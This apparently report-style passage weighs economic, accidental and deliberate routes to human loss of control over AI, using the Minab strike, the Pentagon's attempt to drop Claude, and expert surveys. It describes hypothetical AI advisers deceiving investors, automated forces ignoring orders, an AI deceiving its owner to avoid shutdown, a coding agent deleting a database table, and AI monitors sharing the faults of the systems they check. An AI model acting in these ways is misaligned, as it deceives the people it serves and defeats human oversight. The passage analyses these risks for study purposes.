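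Christiano replied that such powers might stop working before anyone formally took them away. Investors might try to use their profits to change the world, while AI advisers deceived them into thinking they had succeeded. Military leaders might find that their automated forces ignored an order. These dangers are real, but they depend on machines that deceive or disobey, and the economic argument was supposed to show how people could lose control without such faults.

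Kulveit and colleagues reply that even obedient machines could put people's rights at risk. People won many of those rights partly because states needed educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. A government that needed none of these would have less reason to respect those rights.

Oil-rich countries provide a rough test, since their governments can raise a lot of money without taxing people's work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government has less economic need for its citizens' consent. But Norway still needs its citizens to do most of the country's work, so it hasn't faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

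### Can people change their minds later?

Societies have reversed harmful choices before, even profitable ones such as adding lead to petrol. If people disliked what machines were doing to their economy, they could presumably restrict the machines.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that people would eventually be unable to take back the work they had delegated to AI. Something like 100 billion AI employees would collectively be much more powerful than humans and could stop them. Christiano also wrote in *What failure looks like* that a country that slowed down by itself would soon fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend some of their growing wealth on opposing restrictions, so political attempts to protect people's economic power might fail as well.

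These replies are convincing about the late stages and much weaker about the early ones. A country whose citizens could still run its farms and power stations could slow down, though doing so would put it at a disadvantage. But people might have little reason to slow down then, because they would be getting richer and the machines would be working well.

The argument also assumes that AI keeps advancing while people lose their place in the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such accounts share. This assumption is open to doubt, because if millions of people lost their wages, many companies would lose their customers and might stop paying for more AI. Governments and other AI-run companies could replace some of that demand,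 but a severe recession or political revolt might interrupt the process while people could still reverse it.

### Could AI help people supervise AI?

The delivery company dropped its human check because a person took 60 seconds to examine a route that software had produced in one second. Another program could check the routes just as quickly. If it sent only the most doubtful 2% to the supervisor, the supervisor could spend 50 times as long on each one as when checking every route, in the same total time. Competition would then be compatible with better human oversight.

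However, the second program has to catch the right 2%. Christiano argued that if machines became more sophisticated than people, people would need other machines to police them, and those machines could develop the same faults. AI judges also share many of the errors of the models they check, though checkers built in different ways can reduce this problem. Competitors might not pay for good checks, and this may be the harder problem. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on preventing civilian casualties, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that would protect civilians and therefore don't get them.

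### Military drones

Electronic jamming in the war between Russia and Ukraine has given both armies a reason to make drones more autonomous. A drone that depends on a pilot's radio signal is useless once the enemy blocks that signal, so manufacturers have added software that can guide the drone through the last part of an attack. An army that refused to use such software would lose more drones, which is the kind of pressure that worried Warwick.

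But the two armies also fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control. Competition can therefore favour keeping a human operator when that works.

Automatic targeting also has serious limits. Ihor Matviyuk runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), he says that it finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. An army whose software misses that many targets would lose more by removing its human operators than it would gain in speed. Better software could quickly remove this reason to keep them, so the protection is only temporary.

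### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The US military went much further in delegating the planning of attacks during the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. It relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps plan strikes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

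In a clip played in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war in Iraq, while one person planned twice as many for the Iran war in two weeks. If that person worked 40 hours a week, they spent an average of 2.4 minutes on each target. Palantir sells the software, so the comparison may be flattering, but it shows what the company thinks its customers want.

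The chief executive, Alex Karp, has been just as open about the competitive reasoning. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), he said that cutting the time between finding a target and destroying it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Anyone who believes this will find it hard to defend a human check that slows the process.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the best account comes from officials who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

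The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as military. Satellite images had shown separate walls and entrances by 2017. One analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to that database. The old classification went into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

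Several things then made it less likely that anyone would notice. Planners were under pressure to produce an overwhelming first attack, and Maven had reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected the software to flag stale intelligence, though nobody has explained why. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut most of the Pentagon staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. At Central Command, which ran the attack, that team went from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

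People disagree about how much of this to blame on the software. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans, and Matviyuk thought the missile had gone to the coordinates it was given. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But the person making the final decision can still have too little time or information to disagree with the recommendation. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing targets had become so short that meaningful human control was increasingly difficult.

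The strike is strong evidence that armed forces will delegate important work to AI before they have good ways of checking it, but not that the US lost control of its weapons. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes, the reporting doesn't show that an AI decided by itself to attack the school. The missiles went where people had sent them, and commanders could have cancelled the attack or stopped using Maven.

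Competition is also only a partial explanation. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so an adversary did create some of the hurry. But no adversary forced Hegseth to cut the civilian-harm staff. Careful review would not have required an enormous workforce either. Spending ten minutes on each of the first 1,000 targets would have taken 167 hours, which seven teams working around the clock could have completed in a day. Planners could also have spread the work over the preceding weeks.

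The extra speed may have been worth less than the planners thought. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the number and pace of strikes with victory, and the war was still going on nearly nine months after it began. Suppose that in the two-army game the speed advantage is really worth 3, but both generals believe it is worth 10. Both will still drop human approval, which will be a mistake even by their own standards. Some of what looks like irresistible competitive pressure may therefore be misjudgement about what wins wars.

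There is also little evidence so far that AI makes targeting more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced early military AI in Somalia, and found no evidence that the AI reduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that the AI caused it. After the school strike in Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that look for inconsistencies people may have missed, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that they had already caught some. This supports the idea that AI can strengthen oversight, although Palantir added the tools only after the strike.

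### What happened when the Pentagon tried to remove Claude

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic showed how hard it is to remove an AI system that people rely on. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its model Claude, which was part of Maven, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's spokesman said it did not want to develop weapons that operated without human involvement, according to Blaze Media's *Why Big Tech's biggest just signed on* (2026), but the two sides could not agree. In early March 2026, Hegseth ordered the military to phase out Claude within six months.

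Many users resisted. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some delayed, and others planned to return to Claude once the dispute was over. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. One contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Futurism's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It* reports that, despite an order from the president to stop, commanders said they would keep using Claude until they had a viable substitute.

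This is good evidence for the last step of the economic route, in which switching a system off becomes disruptive. Claude had been on classified networks for only a couple of years, and removing it was already disruptive enough that officers put off obeying an order to do so. But Claude did nothing to prevent its removal. People who found it useful resisted, and staff were beginning to comply because, as one official put it, nobody wanted to end a career over it. Staff also still knew how to do some of the work by hand. They may be less able to do Maven's work that way, since the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

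The dispute also showed that one supplier can do little by refusing to limit how far the military automates. Google left Project Maven after more than 3,000 of its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took its place. Google later dropped its restrictions and became a candidate to replace Claude, alongside OpenAI and xAI.

### AI companies' calls to slow down

Some of the companies in the race say they would like everyone to go more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he was especially worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. Human checks could become a bottleneck in AI research, as they did at the delivery company.

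Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own but said the other two would require coordination. This is what one would expect from the two-army game, because a company can let inspectors in by itself, but slowing down alone may just give a rival the lead. Inspectors also help with verification, since a company is more likely to slow down if it can tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

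Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop a stronger one. It also reports that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei still rejected a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

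There are good reasons to be suspicious of such proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead might like rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Karpf concluded that governments should regulate the industry instead of trusting it to police itself. But a six-week delay sets back even a leader, so it is better evidence of real concern than an essay.

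The delay also shows that companies are not completely trapped. Amodei says safer practices can attract employees and customers, which leads other companies to copy them. In the game, this would work like a reward for keeping human approval, and any reward above 4 would be enough. Governments may be harder to persuade. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading AI companies supported Amodei's September proposal, but Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

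### A separate route, or a cause of the others?

Competition can contribute to loss of control in ways that don't involve handing over authority. A developer in a hurry may skip a safety test, which makes an accident more likely. An arms race puts more autonomous weapons within reach of thieves and plotters. Chin gives the example of an AI race that leads an authoritarian government to use AI to attack another country's autonomous weapons. Christiano has said that competitive pressure is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem.

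One way to separate the economic route from these cases is to ask whether people would still have lost control if every machine had done what its owner intended and nobody had wanted them to lose it. If so, the route was economic. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario passes this test. Christiano's passes only in part, because some of its machines pursue the wrong goals, and Kasirzadeh's fails if the final cyberattack is deliberate. No real case from 2025 or 2026 passes, because people had not lost control in any of them.

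Some disagreements about competition are about whether to count it as one route to a takeover or as a cause that makes several routes more likely. As a made-up example, suppose the chance of a takeover is 4% by accident, 2% by deliberate action and 3% by the economic route, with no overlap, and that without competition these figures would be 1%, 1% and 0%. Accidents are then the most likely route, but competition accounts for seven of the nine percentage points. Somebody who worries most about accidents and somebody who worries most about competition could therefore agree on all of these numbers.

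## Which route do experts and incident records suggest is likelier?

Several research groups have asked experts for something close to real estimates for each route, which would be more useful than the invented 4%, 2% and 3%. Their surveys asked about AI in general, not a takeover by robots, and used very different definitions of disaster, so their results can look contradictory even where the experts might agree.

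### A 2021 survey of AI risk researchers

Early surveys asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, but not how it would happen. In one from 2012 to 2014, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Seventy-five of them replied.

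| Scenario | Median probability | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| One superintelligent AI with hostile goals quickly takes over | 10% to 12.5% | Accidental |
| Many AI systems seek influence until people can't regain control | 10% to 12.5% | Accidental |
| AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people gradually lose their influence | 10% to 12.5% | Economic, with some error |
| AI leads to a devastating war | 10% to 12.5% | Any of the three |
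| People deliberately misuse AI in some other way | 10% to 12.5% | Deliberate |
| Other | 20% | Unclear |

The second and third scenarios come from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In the first three scenarios, AI systems with the wrong goals end up in control. The median researcher gave these three a total of 50%, which is more than the sum of their separate medians because researchers favoured different scenarios among the three.

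Each of the five scenarios averaged 15% to 18%, so the two accidental ones together received 30% to 36%, about twice as much as either the economic scenario or the deliberate one.

This lead may only reflect how the survey divided up the options. A respondent with no opinion who split 100% evenly among the six options would give each about 17%, and the accidental route would come out ahead because it covered two of them. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence. If the survey had listed terrorism and coups separately, the deliberate route might have matched the accidental one.

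The researchers also disagreed strongly, which the averages don't show. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher, and 77% of the researchers gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. They weren't very confident in their answers either, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The catastrophe in the question included futures in which humanity survived but used AI so badly that it fell permanently and drastically short of its potential, as well as takeovers. The answers are also more than five years old, and opinions were already changing when they were given. Of the researchers, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field, though this may be because they had come to take other scenarios more seriously.

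### The MIT and University of Queensland study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent study, with 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

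Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Five of the risks are relevant to comparing the routes.

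| Risk | Experts in the area | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts' figure for weapons and cyberattacks, which are deliberate by definition, is about four percentage points higher than the 17% for AI pursuing its own goals. That difference is too small to mean much. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes 17%, and the two figures come from partly different groups of experts.

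### What counted as a catastrophe

These percentages cover a period of five years and include catastrophes far less severe than a takeover. An event would qualify if it caused $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level of harm that applied, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody.

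Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already did more than $10 billion in damage every year. Ordinary crime could cause even $100 billion in losses. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five years at that rate would total nearly $105 billion, although AI would be responsible for only part of it.

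News coverage can obscure what these figures include. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens by putting the odds at one in five that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that might kill millions of people. The one in five also includes purely financial disasters, but the article doesn't explain this until it gives the full definition further down.

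The non-financial thresholds are uneven too. A worldwide authoritarian regime that nobody could remove is at the same level as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might belong closer to 100 million. Only a few of the outcomes at this level resemble a takeover, and nobody knows how many of the experts' points went to them.

### Matching the risks to the routes

"Dangerous capabilities" has the highest figure in the table, but it can't be assigned to a single route. It covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy themselves, and the harm may come from malicious people, misaligned AI or some other failure. Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that a harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if a human has to use the AI to cause it, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally happen through misuse, misalignment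 or accident.

Which route ranks higher could depend on how this mixed category divides between accidents and misuse. As an illustration, if none of the risks overlap and 13 of the category's 21.5 points are accidents and 8.5 are misuse, accidents total 30 points and misuse 29.5. If instead 8.5 are accidents and 13 are misuse, misuse leads by 34 to 25.5.

The category for AI pursuing its own goals is also wider than it sounds. One expert included a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's database while working through its own list of subtasks, and reasoned that the same mistake with a government database of airline passengers would cause mayhem. It might, but if people could stop the agent, it would be a malfunction rather than a loss of control. Another expert expected many narrow AI systems to cause smaller economic and social damage within five years, and thought this more likely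 than a single superintelligence going wrong.

The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so it is mainly a cause of accidents, even though it resembles the economic route. Power centralisation means that AI concentrates wealth and power in the hands of certain people or groups, so people would still be in charge. It could result from a deliberate seizure of power or from a company having a very successful product.

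The risk called loss of human agency and autonomy matches the economic route more closely. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes it as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, until people may be disempowered. It isn't among the five risks that experts rated most severe. But the study's five-year horizon is short for handing over an economy, so it would probably understate this route even if the experts were right about everything.

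The second set of estimates is more informative about prevention. With practical safeguards, the estimate for competitive dynamics falls the most, by 58%, followed by AI pursuing its own goals (nearly half), weapons and cyberattacks (about 43%), and power centralisation (39%). One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it. Experts may have imagined quite different safeguards, though, since Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description brief.

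It would also be a mistake to add these risks together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85,

or 85%. If they were all different descriptions of one disaster, it would still be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophes to be correlated, and they didn't ask for a combined figure.

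### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, compared with 35% for the public.

The forecasters' explanations partly separate the routes. They most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The first and last groups therefore each include both accidents and misuse. Military systems could fall under either, since the Patriot shootdowns were accidents and a robot-backed coup would be misuse.

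Fifty deaths is also a very low threshold for judging the risk of a takeover, since a single airliner crash can kill several times as many. The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years because of AI. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

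The 1% is less than a twentieth of the 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues report for dangerous capabilities over almost the same period. The panels and questions differ, but the gap suggests that most of the catastrophes in the Delphi study were much smaller. Mass death is also not the same as a takeover, and the forecasters' figure covers all AI-related catastrophes of this size, whether caused by accident or misuse.

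Another forecast relates more closely to the deliberate route. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. When the forecast doesn't assume rapid progress, the same experts expect little change. A rise in authoritarianism could contribute to a seizure of power with loyal machines, but democracies have also declined without AI, often under elected leaders.

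### Researchers' worries and officials' threats

A survey that *Nature* covered in April 2026 gives a very different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who had written recent papers on AI. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the replies into categories.

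| Main worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development for profit | 3.2% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Malicious use is well ahead of alignment and existential risk combined. "Misuse" should not be counted with malicious use, however, because O'Donovan and colleagues use the term for incorrect or inappropriate uses of AI. Someone who trusts a chatbot's medical advice could be misusing it in this sense without wanting to hurt anyone.

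One respondent said they weren't worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue, but about what people would do with much stupider AI for their own benefit. The roboticists who think misuse is the likelier danger hold a similar view. But the question was about worry, not likelihood, and people may worry most about something that is already happening or affects their own work. A researcher could think an accidental takeover likelier than a deliberate one and still worry more about fraud than about either.

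The replies also depended on how capable the researchers expected AI to become. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is inevitable. Of those who thought so, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The survey took place in June and July 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then, so some researchers who dismissed such worries because AI was too limited might answer differently today.

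The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 current and former American officials, military officers and other experts, who responded between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the three greatest AI threats to US national security.

The same people took loss of control seriously. A third expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, which is very close to this report's definition of loss of control. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of a rogue AI built for cyber operations, and 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system had been set up. Most thought the main nuclear danger was launching or escalating by mistake, for example after a false warning, rather than a deliberate attack.

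A group can rank misuse as the greatest threat and still expect a serious accident. National security officials spend much of their time thinking about adversaries, which may explain part of the ranking. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, and the organisers' interests could have influenced their choice of questions. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that recent incidents in which people lost control of leading AI models came after the survey closed, and was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

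### How far to trust the experts

The wording of a question can make one route more prominent than another. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in a large survey by the research group AI Impacts because, he argued, its way of asking promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, researchers had to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and half of them said 5% or more.

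Open questions have the opposite weakness. They can understate concern about unfamiliar dangers, because few people think of these without a prompt. The AI Impacts result is still compatible with the 3.4% who named existential risk to O'Donovan and colleagues, because a researcher might see a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about widespread job losses that seemed almost certain.

The results depend as much on who answered as on how the questions were worded. O'Donovan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 people, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. Saeri and colleagues partly relied on experts who volunteered, and each expert rated only the risks they specialised in. Specialists in misaligned AI or cyberweapons are probably more worried about their own subject than most people are. If this bias were equally strong in both groups, it would inflate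 both figures without changing their order, but nobody has shown that it is.

Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The superforecasters who went through Carlsmith's premises followed this pattern. Carlsmith's figure can't help compare the routes in any case, because it covers only AI that seeks power without anyone intending it to.

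The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", though more evidence about how AI behaves might eventually narrow these differences. In their review, Uuk and colleagues found only weak plausibility for most of the components that a loss of control would need. They warn that regulators who overestimate the danger may neglect more immediate harms that are easier to measure. They also recommend analysing loss of control separately from misuse, which the Delphi category of dangerous capabilities makes impossible. Weak evidence for the accidental route doesn't make the other two more likely, since all three may be unlikely or researchers may not yet have run the right tests.

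### Counting real incidents

Incident databases have the advantage of recording actual events. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, largely from the news. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify that database's entries, and the OECD's monitor automatically searches news articles for new cases. Counting the deliberate and accidental entries would show which are more common in these databases.

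The first difficulty is that MIT's classification can label an accidental loss of control as intentional. It counts a harm as intentional if the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the one pursuing the goal can be an AI. If an AI deceived its owner to stay switched on, the harm would count as intentional. But any loss of control that followed would be accidental if nobody had trained or told the AI to do this. Treating every intentional entry as misuse would therefore misclassify some of the most worrying accidents.

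Other coding schemes classify incidents by whether the system was designed to do harm, which doesn't show whether anyone intended the harm that occurred. The Patriot missile system was designed to destroy aircraft, but nobody wanted it to destroy the British Tornado. Voice-cloning software has plenty of harmless uses, but fraudsters deliberately use it to rob people.

The entries also vary widely in scope. OECD's *AI-Enabled Military Systems Escalate Global Security Risks* (2025) is a single entry that covers missile guidance, electronic warfare and hypersonic weapons in Russia, China, Japan and Ukraine. It combines harm that had already occurred in Ukraine with possible harm elsewhere. A simple count would give it the same weight as an entry about a robot kicking a child.

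### Why a count would mislead

Even if every incident were coded correctly, there would still be a bias in which incidents get reported. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-assisted frauds and 1,000 robot accidents in a year, and that journalists write about 10% of the frauds but only 1% of the accidents. A database built from the news would contain 100 frauds and 10 accidents, so 91% of its incidents would be deliberate, compared with half of those that actually happened.

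Injury records would give nearly the opposite picture. The workplace deaths and compensation claims that Layne and Suresh and colleagues studied are overwhelmingly accidents, because those records document what happens to people at work. Most of the claims were also too minor for a newspaper to cover. A researcher could therefore make either route look dominant for physical robots by choosing which records to count. Some robot cases can't be coded reliably. When a humanoid kicked a boy in Xinjiang, for example, it wasn't clear whether a person was operating it remotely.

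A more basic problem is that common incidents may say little about rare disasters. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 incidents are deliberate, and that one deliberate incident in a million grows into a loss of control, compared with one accident in 10,000. The expected numbers of losses of control per 1,000 incidents are then

deliberate: 900 × 0.000001 = 0.0009

accidental: 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

If accidents were 100 times as likely as deliberate incidents to escalate into a loss of control, the accidental route would be about 11 times as likely overall, even though accidents made up only a tenth of the incidents. If deliberate incidents were instead 100 times as likely to escalate, the deliberate route would be 900 times as likely. We can't determine from the databases which rates are right, because they contain no takeovers of any kind and the great majority of their entries involve small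 harms.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected hundreds of risks from published frameworks and classified about 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional, with the rest unclear or possibly either. These are counts of risks that somebody has written about, which people sometimes confuse with counts of incidents. The collection has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

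These percentages measure what authors choose to discuss. Ten reports can repeat the same story about a rogue AI even if it never happened. A near tie between intentional and unintentional risks is therefore evidence that writers take both seriously, but not that the two are equally likely.

### The evidence side by side

| Source | What it measures | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021 | How an AI-caused existential catastrophe would happen, if one did | Accidental, though that route had more of the scenarios |
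| Saeri and colleagues | Chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030 | Deliberate, by less than the margin of error |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Likely causes of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | No clear lead, with errors and cyberattacks both at the top |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | What AI researchers worried about most in 2024 | Deliberate |
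| Institute for Security and Technology | Greatest AI threats to US national security | Deliberate overall, but accidental for nuclear weapons |
| Incident databases | Harms that somebody reported, most of them small | Neither, because the result depends on reporting and coding |
| Slattery and colleagues | Risks described in publications | About even, but this isn't a measure of likelihood |
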